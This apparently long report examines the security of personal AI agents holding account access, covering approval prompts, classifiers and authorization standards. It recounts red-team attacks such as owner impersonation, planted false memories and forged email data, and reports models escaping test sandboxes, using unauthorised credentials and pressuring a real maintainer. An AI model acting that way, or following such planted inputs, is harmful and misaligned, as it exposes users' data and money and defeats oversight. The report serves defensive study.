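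Results for Anthropic's auto mode, which works similarly, vary much more. In Anthropic's own figures from the first release, reported by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, the classifier blocked 0.4% of safe actions and missed 17% of real cases of the agent overreaching. An outside test described by Machine Heart found a miss rate of 81% across 128 scenarios in which it was unclear what the user had permitted. Many of the risky actions in that test were file edits, which bypassed the classifier.

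The 81% comes from deliberately difficult cases, so it doesn't measure the miss rate in ordinary use. But users often give personal agents ambiguous permission. For example, "Deal with my mail" leaves unclear whether the agent may cancel a subscription.

A simple calculation shows roughly how much these differences matter. Suppose an agent attempts 40 actions a day that might need approval, and one a month is harmful. In a 30-day month, that is 1,200 actions, of which 1,199 are harmless. Over a year, 12 are harmful.

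If the user sees every request and carelessly approves 86.4% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did, about 10.4 of the 12 harmful requests each year go ahead. To let only one through, the user would have to catch 11 of the 12, or 92%.

Suppose the software asks only about actions it considers risky, and assume it flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. The user then sees about 61 prompts a month instead of 1,200. If having fewer prompts makes them as alert as Anthropic's testers were early in a session, they catch 17% of the harmful actions they are asked about.

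| Who decides | Prompts the user sees each month | Harmful actions that go ahead each year, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 1,200 | 10.4 |
| The user, for actions the software flags as risky | About 61 | 10.2 |
| A second model that catches 89% | None | 1.3 |
| A second model that misses 81%, as in the outside test | None | 9.7 |

Cutting the prompts by 95% barely changes the number of harmful actions that go ahead, because the user's extra attention only just makes up for the harmful actions the software fails to flag. The cut would help a lot more if users read the remaining prompts carefully. If they caught half of the harmful actions they were shown, 6.6 would go ahead.

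The second model looks much better in the best case but hardly better in the worst. At the 0.4% error rate that Anthropic reported, it would also block about five harmless actions a month. If the product asked the user about every blocked action, the user might approve the harmful ones along with the harmless ones, which would remove most of the benefit. Codex avoids much of this problem by telling the agent to try something else before asking the user.

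The calculation wrongly assumes that all harmful actions are equally likely to be caught and do equal damage. An attacker will look for the ones that the reviewer misses. A leaked bank statement is also worse than an unwanted restaurant booking, and this difference in severity is a good reason to block the agent from taking a few actions at all, such as money transfers.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in these results, since an agent that rarely stops to ask is a more attractive product. Still, the evidence against relying on people to check every action is strong. It supports using a second model for routine decisions, as long as firm limits protect anything whose loss would seriously harm the user. None of these error rates come from dots, so they don't show how often the check on a dot's actions fails.

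### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode sets a firmer limit, one that doesn't rely on a model or a person to recognise an attack. OpenAI first released it in February 2026 for enterprise and other managed accounts, and announced on 4 June that it was coming to personal accounts (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026).

Lockdown Mode targets one of the three conditions in Willison's lethal trifecta, the ability to send information out. It limits ChatGPT's browsing to stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. It also stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web, since an image request could leak data just as a page request could.

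OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists other features that the setting switches off:

- deep research, which searches many sources to write a report
- agent mode
- file downloads for data analysis
- network access for code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace

On personal accounts, it also blocks live access to outside services and changes made by connected apps wherever these conflict with its protections. ChatGPT's finance and shopping-agent features stop working.

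The other two conditions remain, because a user can still upload private files, and a stored web page or an uploaded document can still contain hostile instructions. Those instructions can't easily make ChatGPT send the user's files anywhere, but they might make it give a wrong answer, such as recommending a fraudulent supplier. OpenAI doesn't promise that leaks are impossible, because data may still leave through an enabled app.

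Lockdown Mode also has exceptions that users could overlook. It does not restrict Codex's network access, change ChatGPT's memory, or stop users from sharing a conversation. Users can also turn the mode off for a single chat.

The main drawback of Lockdown Mode is that it makes ChatGPT much less useful as an agent. Jungco, in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users*, suggests that companies may need to decide when employees should use it, for example with confidential documents. OpenAI doesn't list dots among the features Lockdown Mode affects. But dots usually browse live websites, send messages and buy things, and they could do little of that under these restrictions. Someone who wants a dot to book restaurants can't also have this kind of protection for it.

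### Who should carry the risk

OpenAI leaves much of this choice to the user. It puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features that connect its products to the network, and says it will remove a label once it has reduced the risk enough for general use. It acknowledges that the industry hasn't fully dealt with some of these risks, but argues that some people may be comfortable with them and should be able to decide for themselves.

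OpenAI tells users of the cloud browser to check website addresses, sign-in previews, screenshots and confirmation requests. This can be criticized for shifting responsibility from the company that built the agent to a person who is less able to judge it. If something goes wrong, the record may show that the user approved the action, but evidence from coding agents suggests that most people would have done the same. OpenAI's own researchers warn that asking too often risks tired or uninformed approval. Such approval is weak evidence of consent, regardless of who legally pays for an agent's purchases.

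OpenAI's position is more convincing for decisions that people make once and can think about, such as whether to connect a bank account. Most adults can understand that choice. Xcelcor sensibly recommends starting with a website where a mistake would do little harm.

The case for relying on the user's approval is much less convincing for the fortieth prompt of the day. OpenAI can compare requests across many users and test how often people miss a dangerous one, whereas a user sees only their own prompts and may not learn that one was harmful until the money or data is gone.

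## Experiments on how easily agents with accounts are misled

Approval prompts and outbound checks matter most once someone has misled the model. Researchers have studied how often that happens by attacking agents that had working accounts, and by running large sets of prepared attacks against a model in a test environment. The live studies are more realistic but small. The larger tests measure the percentage of attacks that succeed, which depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets.

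### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* describes an experiment from early 2026 in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent had its own rented virtual machine, an email address and a Discord account, and could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a human owner, and most of the attacks came from people the owner had given no authority.

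The researchers describe eleven cases in which the agents failed and five in which the attacks didn't work. They were looking for weaknesses and did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so readers can't estimate from the study how often such agents fail.

One researcher got an agent called Ash to disclose other people's emails simply by arguing with it. The researcher complained about lost emails, rejected each of Ash's suggestions and accused it of a breach of privacy, for which Ash apologised. Then the researcher said time was running out and asked for a table of every email since the day before. Ash returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, with senders and subjects. When asked, it also sent the full text of nine messages.

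Another agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted the Social Security number, bank details and medical history of an invented owner. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it with nothing removed.

The researcher then told Jarvis that the bank account number in one message was wrong and asked it to correct the stored copy. Jarvis probably could have edited the message directly, as the researcher pointed out, because it shared storage with the mail server. It refused several times and said it would handle mail only through the proper interface. It was right to refuse, but it had already given the researcher, a stranger, a copy of that mail.

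In the most damaging attack, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner, Chris, by changing their own Discord display name to "Chris". In their existing channel, Ash detected that the account's permanent ID did not match and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof of identity. Ash deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the researcher administrative access.

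Software that checks the account ID before the model sees a message would prevent this. OpenClaw's pairing codes should now stop a stranger who opens a new private chat, but not one who sends an email.

Doug and Mira, the two agents running on Claude, received an email from someone who claimed to be their owner, Andy. The email warned that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts, and it told the agents to stop obeying the impostor. Both agents correctly refused. But they checked the story by messaging Andy's Discord account, one of the accounts the email said were stolen. An impostor would have given the same reassuring answer, so if the email had been true, the agents would probably have kept obeying the impostor.

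The worst leaks involved Ash and Jarvis, which both ran on Kimi K2.5, the weaker of the two models. Doug and Mira, which ran on the stronger one, still carried out most of the file commands that strangers gave them. The researchers did not try the same attacks on both models, so these results are a poor comparison.

### Planting false memories

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, a study from April, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) connected OpenClaw to real Gmail and Stripe accounts (Stripe processes card payments) and to the files on a Mac mini. They measured how often they succeeded in causing 12 kinds of harm, including financial loss, leaks of private data and the destruction of files. They tested four models, running 88 cases five times on each.

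An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without stopping to ask. The researchers confirmed the action outside the agent, for instance by checking that an email had arrived or that Stripe had recorded a refund.

In 12 of the 88 cases, the researchers sent only the request meant to trigger the harm. In the other 76, they first planted a false memory, changed the files that set the agent's identity and rules, or added a skill with a hidden payload. They usually sent the trigger in a later session.

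| What the researchers planted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| False memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 89.2% | 83.3% |
| Altered identity or rules | 33.1% | 63.1% | 85.4% | 75.4% |
| Malicious skill | 55.4% | 57.7% | 88.5% | 71.5% |

Each figure in the "nothing" row comes from only 60 runs, so the 10% for Opus 4.6 means six attacks worked. The increase after planting is too large to be due to chance and appears in every model.

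These rates probably overstate what a stranger could achieve by email. The test software sent its prompts through Telegram, the kind of channel an owner uses, and the agents accepted false memories in at least 87.5% of attempts. An agent should generally remember what its owner tells it. The results are a better measure of what happens after an attacker has got something into the agent's files.

Wang and colleagues also tested several defences. One, a security skill that made Sonnet 4.5 go through a checklist before acting, cut the attack success rate to 17.5% for false memories and 9.2% for altered identity files. Malicious skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time because their code could run without the model examining it.

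Telling agents to get the owner's approval before changing their memory or identity files cut the average success rate of attempts to plant malicious changes from 87% to 5%. The rule also blocked most legitimate updates. Agents had recorded all of these without it, but recorded only 0.5% to 13.2% once it was added, depending on the model. The owner could approve the rest by hand, but would have to tell the useful updates from the malicious ones.

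### Misleading an agent without giving it orders

An attacker can also mislead an agent with false data, even if the model ignores every hidden instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) shows this with the email assistants in ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers sent an email whose body contained a forged record of another email that listed a different sender. When the user asked who had sent the message, both assistants named the forged sender.

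This could let a stranger get around a sensible precaution, such as a user telling an agent to act only on mail from their accountant. The stranger could pose as the accountant without breaking into the accountant's account. The mail service records who sent the message, so ordinary software could check the sender more reliably than the model can.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes live tests on Gmail and Notion accounts filled with invented people and health details. Misleading descriptions of a task got agents to disclose private information. There were too few tests to show reliably how often this works, but the finding fits the behaviour of Jarvis, which withheld a number when asked for it by name but sent it when asked for the email that contained it.

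### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Until late 2025, the low attack success rates published for most prompt injection defences were very weak evidence that the defences worked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others meant to stop users from getting forbidden material out of a model. The original papers gave attack success rates near zero for most of them. Attacks designed for each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

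The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks. An adaptive attacker instead tries a message, sees the result, changes the message and tries again. Nasr and colleagues did this with several kinds of search software and ran an online competition with over 500 participants.

Two of the defences were Spotlighting, which uses markers to distinguish trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Standard attacks on them succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to the defences succeeded over 95% of the time against both. People in the competition found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

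Developers have since made models much harder to mislead, and Anthropic now tests with adaptive attackers. In a browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards around the model, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. Anthropic's improved safeguards reduced that to 1.4%.

The same model can be much easier to mislead in some tasks than in others. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from its system card, the document in which a developer publishes a model's test results. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attacks succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and attackers allowed 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time with safeguards.

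The next models did better. Anthropic reported in a June 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026) gives coding figures from the same card, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the model that followed in July.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success | Reported by |
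|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | 100 per environment | 8.0% without safeguards, 1.4% with the improved ones | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
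| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

The table's figures for Opus 4.5 are the share of all attacks that succeeded, whereas the 200-attempt figures for Opus 4.6 are how often an attacker succeeded at least once. The difference between 1.4% and 57.1% therefore does not mean that the newer model was forty times worse.

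The Decoder also reports that attackers never succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is a good result, and the most relevant one for an agent that signs in to websites, but it doesn't rule out a small risk. If the attacker had one try at each scenario, a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass all 129 more than half the time.

Outside researchers have found attacks that work on models with very good scores. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet asked Fable 5 to summarise a folder of code that contained a planted attack. In four runs out of ten, the model downloaded and ran a stranger's script without properly inspecting it or asking the user.

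This result is consistent with the 0.41% in the table, because that figure averages over many attacks, including weak ones, while veganmosfet searched for one that worked and then repeated it. Attackers would do the same. The search took some effort because most of the candidates set off the safety classifiers. Ten runs are too few to give a precise rate.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests models on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. It also calls its benchmark the only known one to have had any success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but that does not invalidate the successful attacks.

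The detailed figures in the table all concern Anthropic's models, and the company has already released newer ones. The general trend since 2025 is that a single ordinary attack on a leading model now usually fails, but a persistent attacker can sometimes find one that works.

### How small rates add up

A personal agent may read hostile messages for years, so a low failure rate per message can still add up to a high risk. Let *p* be the chance that one hostile message misleads the agent, and *n* the number of hostile messages it reads. The chance that it resists one message is 1 − *p*. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it resists all of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one message succeeds is therefore:

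P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an agent reads 200 hostile messages in a year, or slightly fewer than four a week.

| Chance per message | After 20 messages | After 200 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 63% | 99% |

Cutting the rate from 0.5% to 0.1% makes a big difference over a year, but the attacker can cancel it out by sending five times as many messages, which is fairly easy by email.

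Rates of this size are plausible for recent models. If the 2.0% for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test is the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts, the chance of success per attempt is about 0.13%.

The independence assumption is wrong, though, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. It overstates the risk when hostile messages resemble each other, as they often do, because a model that ignores one will probably ignore a near copy. The overstatement was large in the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, where a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight tries, but attackers needed 200 to reach it.

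The formula underestimates the risk if attackers learn from their failures. Suppose the first 100 messages each have a 0.1% chance of success, and the attacker then finds better wording that raises it to 2% for the next 100. The chance that at least one of the 200 messages succeeds is 88%, compared with 18% if the wording had not improved. A message that plants a false memory can also make later messages more likely to work, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

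An attacker who doesn't care which users are affected needs to send each one only one message. If the message has a 0.1% chance of misleading any given agent, sending it to a million agents should mislead about 1,000 on average. The actual number could be far from 1,000 if the agents all run on the same model, because a message that misleads one may also mislead a large share of the others.

These numbers don't measure how often theft occurs. Estimating how much real users lose would also require knowing how many hostile messages agents receive, what misled agents can reach, and how often a token's scope or an outbound check stops the action. The live experiments can't provide this information because the researchers attacked accounts they had set up for the purpose.

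Thefts through agents are also hard to confirm. The victim has to notice the loss, and someone then has to trace it to a message the agent read, which the attacker may have told the agent to delete. A stolen password can leave the same evidence whether it leaked through an agent or through malware. The number of confirmed cases would therefore be a minimum, probably well below the true number.

### Models that use access nobody gave them

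A model can also misuse access when no attacker is involved. If an obstacle blocks a legitimate task, the model may get around it with a credential or connection it was not supposed to use.

In tests that Anthropic reported in November 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the improvement.

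The weakened sandbox gave the models opportunities that a sound one would not, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often this happens in normal use. But many personal agents, including OpenClaw with its default settings, have similar opportunities.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable, the public version, is the same underlying model as Mythos with added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is available only to approved organisations.

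The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. According to the institute, these included submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though no harm resulted.

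OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how several OpenAI models used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. They then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The disclosure led Anthropic to scan about 141,000 of its own test transcripts, and it found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, which the first scan had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Since Anthropic missed a serious case in a search of its own tests, a provider looking for thefts from its users could easily miss some too.

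In all four cases, an outside company had built the test. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the test was connected to the internet by mistake. A model isn't defying anyone when it breaks into something it has been told is a practice target, so these cases are weaker evidence of misbehaviour than they first appear. They are good evidence that testers need to isolate the test environment, not just tell the model that it is isolated.

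All these tests asked the models to break into something, usually with safeguards turned off. A personal agent sorting mail has much less reason to look for a way around a barrier, and Jarvis refused to bypass the mail interface when a stranger encouraged it to. But agents often run into obstacles, such as an expired login or a file they can't open, and using a spare credential from a nearby folder may be the quickest way past them.

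Test results are also harder to interpret when models can recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

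A model that recognises a test might behave better because of it, in which case the 3.1% would be too low for real use. It might also take more liberties because it treats the target as imaginary. The UK institute checked the second possibility by replaying its scenario and telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often.

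## Technical proposals for narrower permissions

Suppose a plumber emails an invoice for $180, and the user tells their agent to pay it. The agent has to read one message and make one bank transfer.

The usual grant is broad. A Gmail token that permits reading covers the whole mailbox, and the refresh token behind it may have no expiry date. If the agent pays through a signed-in browser session, the bank will generally accept a payment of any size to anyone. OpenAI requires users of dots to take over for money transfers, but the bank does not enforce this rule. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions somebody has authorised.

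### What an OAuth token can limit

When a user agrees to a list of scopes on the provider's consent page, the provider sends a one-time code through the browser instead of the token, and the agent's software exchanges the code for the token. The software must also supply a secret it generated beforehand, so a thief who intercepted only the code could not get the token.

The user sets the scope of access by consenting to it, but mailbox scopes are coarse. A user can grant permission to read mail, for example, but can't limit that permission to this morning's message from the plumber.

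*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that banks would have the same problem. A scope can permit transfers, but it can't specify "$100 to Bob". Adding more scopes would not help much, because there are too many combinations of amount and recipient. Some values also don't exist yet when the user consents, such as the plumber's price, which the agent learns only by opening the email.

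An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets an agent include the details of an action when it requests permission. A bank could then show the user "$180 to this account" and issue a token for that payment alone. If a hidden instruction in an email led the agent to try to pay a stranger, the bank would refuse because the token would not cover that payment. But the agent has to know the details before it requests permission, so the user must approve each payment separately. Although this is manageable for a single bill, a task with a dozen steps would bring back the approval prompts that people click through without reading.

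Two simpler limits protect mainly against token theft. A token that expires after ten minutes is of little use to someone who copies it and tries to use it the next day. A token can also name the one service it is for, using what *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) calls resource indicators, so that the bank would reject a token meant for the mailbox. Neither limit protects against a hostile email that misleads the agent, because the agent is then using a valid token at the service it was issued for.

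Muse and dots both connect to outside accounts, but neither Meta nor OpenAI has announced tokens that work for a single task.

### Working out the permission from the task

Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth, in which the user's request serves as the permission. Each service involved receives the text of the task, and a language model at the service translates it into a short program. Ordinary software then uses the program to work out which calls the service should expect. Services also sign the values they return, so the agent can't alter them on the way to another service.

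In one example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from a Chase account. If Citi signs a statement that the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to the right account and rejects one of $101.

The evaluation of PAuth covered 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for instance by changing the recipient or skipping a budget check. PAuth blocked all 634 calls. When the task descriptions were complete, it let all 100 tasks through without asking the user anything. With the original wording, it let 71 through, because the other 29 were vague or told the agent to look something up and act on it.

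Requests like "Pay the plumber's invoice" are awkward because the amount and account number are in the email rather than in the request. The bank would have to ask the user, or the agent could read the invoice first and submit a complete request for the user to check. A hostile email could not change the payment after that, but a false invoice would still get through if the user didn't notice it was false.

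These results are very good, but the test was favourable because the tasks were mostly clear and the researchers wrote the bad calls in advance instead of letting an attacker adapt. Adoption is the larger obstacle, because every bank and shop would have to run its own language model or rely on a trusted go-between. The model costs at most about four cents per task. Sharma and colleagues ran PAuth with OpenClaw as an experiment, but PAuth isn't part of OpenClaw, and no consumer agent is known to use it.

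### Recording who acted for whom

When an agent pays through the user's browser session, the bank's records show that the user paid. If the payment is wrong, neither the bank nor the user can easily tell from those records whether a person or a program made it.

Token exchange would let a service distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how the agent presents its own credential and the user's token to the authorisation server and gets back a new token that names the user and the agent separately. A bank can then record that this agent paid a plumber on behalf of this user. If the agent passes the job to a helper agent, the token can list the helper too.

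A separate identity, like the ones OpenAI gives its internal agents, also makes it easier to revoke the agent's access. Auth0's *Securing OpenClaw* (2026) points out that a service can then watch for behaviour that would be odd in an agent but normal in a person, or the reverse.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that token exchange records each handover without reducing the authority passed along. A token that lets an agent read documents and send email also contains no rule against emailing those documents to a stranger. Even if an agent's identity were perfectly recorded, it could still obey a hidden instruction to forward the user's mail, although the user would have a clearer log of what happened.

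Some researchers want a permission to become narrower each time one agent passes it to another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called CAPMAS that uses macaroons, tokens that carry conditions such as "amount at most $180". Whoever holds a macaroon can add a condition before passing it on but can't remove one. If the main agent added the $180 limit, a payment helper misled into trying to pay $1,800 could not do so. It could still pay $180 to the wrong account unless another condition restricted the recipient.

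*AI Identity* also describes a way for users to give consent on a separate device. The agent asks the user's identity provider for permission, and the provider sends a prompt directly to the user's phone. An attacker who had taken over the agent's machine, as NebuSec did with Muse, could not answer that prompt.

Consumers mostly can't give their agents separate identities at banks and shops, because those services would have to recognise agents as distinct from their users.

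### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Agents like OpenClaw can use programs called MCP servers, which offer functions such as searching a mailbox. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (July 2026 version) sets out how an agent should get permission to use an MCP server over the internet.

It builds on a draft of OAuth 2.1. The agent must name the server it wants a token for, and each server must reject tokens issued for other servers. If the user has also connected a badly written calendar tool that leaks its token, someone who stole that token could not use it to read the plumber's email, as long as the mail server enforces this rule.

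Agents should also start with few permissions and request more when they need them. For example, if an agent that has so far only read mail tries to send a reply, the server rejects the request and identifies the missing scope, and the agent sends the user back to the consent page.

This design is sensible but has some large gaps. Authorisation is optional. Servers that run on the user's own computer instead take their credentials from the local environment, where OpenClaw's users have had so much trouble. If an internet server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the agent asks for every scope the server lists. The agent also adds new scopes to the old ones each time it asks, so a long-running agent tends to gain permissions and has no procedure for giving them up.

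MCP cannot make a mailbox scope narrower than the mail provider offers. It stops a token from working with a service it wasn't issued for, but an agent that obeys a hostile email uses a valid token with the intended service.

The Agentic AI Foundation expects refresh tokens to become more important as agents keep working long after the user has left. That is probably correct, and it is in tension with the idea that access should end when the task does.

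### Drafts at the standards bodies

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, had several relevant drafts in 2026 but no finished standard for agents.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of companies including AWS, Okta and OpenAI, is the furthest-reaching proposal. It explains how to apply existing standards to agents and does not invent a new protocol. An IETF working group on software identity adopted the draft and had replaced it with its own by September, according to the original draft's page in the IETF's records. The July text was informational, offering advice that would not have bound anyone.

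*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) proposes a way for one application to get a token for another through an identity provider that the second application already trusts. This suits a workplace where the employer runs a single sign-on. It would do little for the plumber's invoice, because a household's bank and mailbox don't usually accept sign-ins from the same provider. The OAuth working group has taken up the draft and intends it to become a standard. The May version was due to expire on 22 November unless the group revised it.

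The *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) would combine evidence of the user's consent with a record of each handover between agents. As of July, it was an individual submission to the IETF without the backing of a working group.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops sign-in standards, has a group working on how users delegate actions to agents. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair it. One of its aims is to distinguish clearly between actions the user started and actions the agent started, a distinction that would be useful to a bank.

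### API keys that OAuth monitoring misses

Suppose the user runs a small business and keeps its bills in an online accounting service. They create an API key there and paste it into the agent's settings so the agent can mark a plumber's invoice as paid.

There is no consent page in this case, and the accounting service that issued the key to the user may not know that an agent can now use it. Columbus points out that an API key given to Muse creates no OAuth grant, so security software that monitors only OAuth grants won't detect the connection. Muse keeps the key in its credential store, away from the agent, but this doesn't make the connection more visible to the user's employer.

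Columbus suggests that a company check the records of who created API keys, the activity of the agent's connectors, and the accounting service's audit log. Even then, a request the agent makes with an API key may look like one from any other program the employee runs.

Home users have a smaller version of this problem. They may check an account's list of connected apps, find no agent there, and wrongly conclude that none has access. Removing an app from that list also doesn't revoke a key. Giving each agent a separate key makes access much easier to withdraw, especially if the service lets the user make the key read-only or set an expiry date. OAuth monitoring probably also misses signed-in browser sessions, for the same reason.

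### Signed payment mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It is meant to let a shop and a payment company verify that a user authorised a particular purchase by an agent. The protocol records the user's approval in a signed digital document called a mandate. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced the protocol's transfer to the alliance, where a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is now developing it.

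Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, set out how version 0.2 works. If the plumber's billing service supported AP2, the payment would go roughly like this:

1. The agent fetches the bill, and the billing service signs it.
2. The agent prepares a checkout mandate for the plumber and a payment mandate for the payment companies. Both contain a hash of the signed bill, a short code that changes if anyone alters the bill.
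3. A screen that no language model controls shows the details to the user. If the user agrees, the system signs both mandates.
4. The user's wallet provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this bill.
5. The billing service checks that the checkout mandate matches the bill it signed, and takes the money.

An attacker who changed $180 to $1,800 after step 3 would break the match, and the payment would fail. Verifiers should also reject a mandate that someone has already used.

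Users can also approve a purchase in advance. They sign an open mandate with limits, such as "this plumber, up to $300", and the agent later signs the final mandate with its own key. The payment companies and the billing service check the final mandate against those limits. This would stop a hidden instruction from sending money to a stranger, provided the open mandate names who may receive the money.

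But developers can leave those limits out. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) found in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* that one of AP2's own sample agents lacked them. That sample was for purchases the user confirms in person, so the user's attention was the main safeguard.

Louck and colleagues then attacked sample agents, running on their default small Gemini models, through the text of product descriptions. In 90% of attempts the agent looked up another user's payment details, and in 56% it assembled a validly signed cart that didn't match what the shop had displayed. One attack contained no instruction, only a false statement about stock or about how two products were related. It led the agent to buy the more expensive product in 73.3% of attempts. A model from another company did so only 1.2% of the time, so models can evidently learn to resist this attack.

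The researchers also built a defence that ties each lookup of payment details to the session that requested it and compares the cart with the displayed listing. In their tests, it blocked the first two attacks without blocking any legitimate purchases. It could not block the false statement because the signed records were consistent, so it asks users to confirm any spending they have not already authorised.

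A dishonest plumber could do something similar by adding "emergency fee, as agreed by phone" to the bill, and every signature would be valid. AP2's security document calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and aims to limit the losses instead. Aviv and colleagues, who catalogued 48 threats to the protocol, conclude that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted.

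They also found no complete public deployment to test in August 2026 and had to build their own. Even a working one might not help with this invoice, because AP2 started with cards and other payments that the seller collects, and bank transfers are still only planned. A plumber who emails a PDF also can't sign the bill in the required form. Muse's one-time card numbers offer less, but people can already use them.

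### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes a cruder approach, which has the advantage that developers can apply it without waiting for banks or standards bodies. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** the agent can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" says that, unless a person or another reliable check supervises it, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: (A) it processes untrusted input, (B) it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and (C) it can change things or communicate externally. Meta based the rule partly on Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta". The main difference is that C covers changes as well as communication, so paying a bill or deleting an inbox counts even if no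 data leaks.

Paying the invoice requires all three, since the agent reads an email from outside, has access to the bank account, and moves money. The developer therefore has to restrict one of them. Without bank access, the agent couldn't pay the invoice. The agent could read only mail from approved senders, which would keep out strangers but not someone who has broken into the plumber's mailbox. Or it could prepare the payment and ask the user to confirm it, which is the most practical choice here.

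That makes security depend on approval prompts again, and Meta acknowledges that a user may approve actions without checking them. It also says that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. Personal agents mostly work in the background, where Meta says the rule fits badly because asking a person is disruptive.

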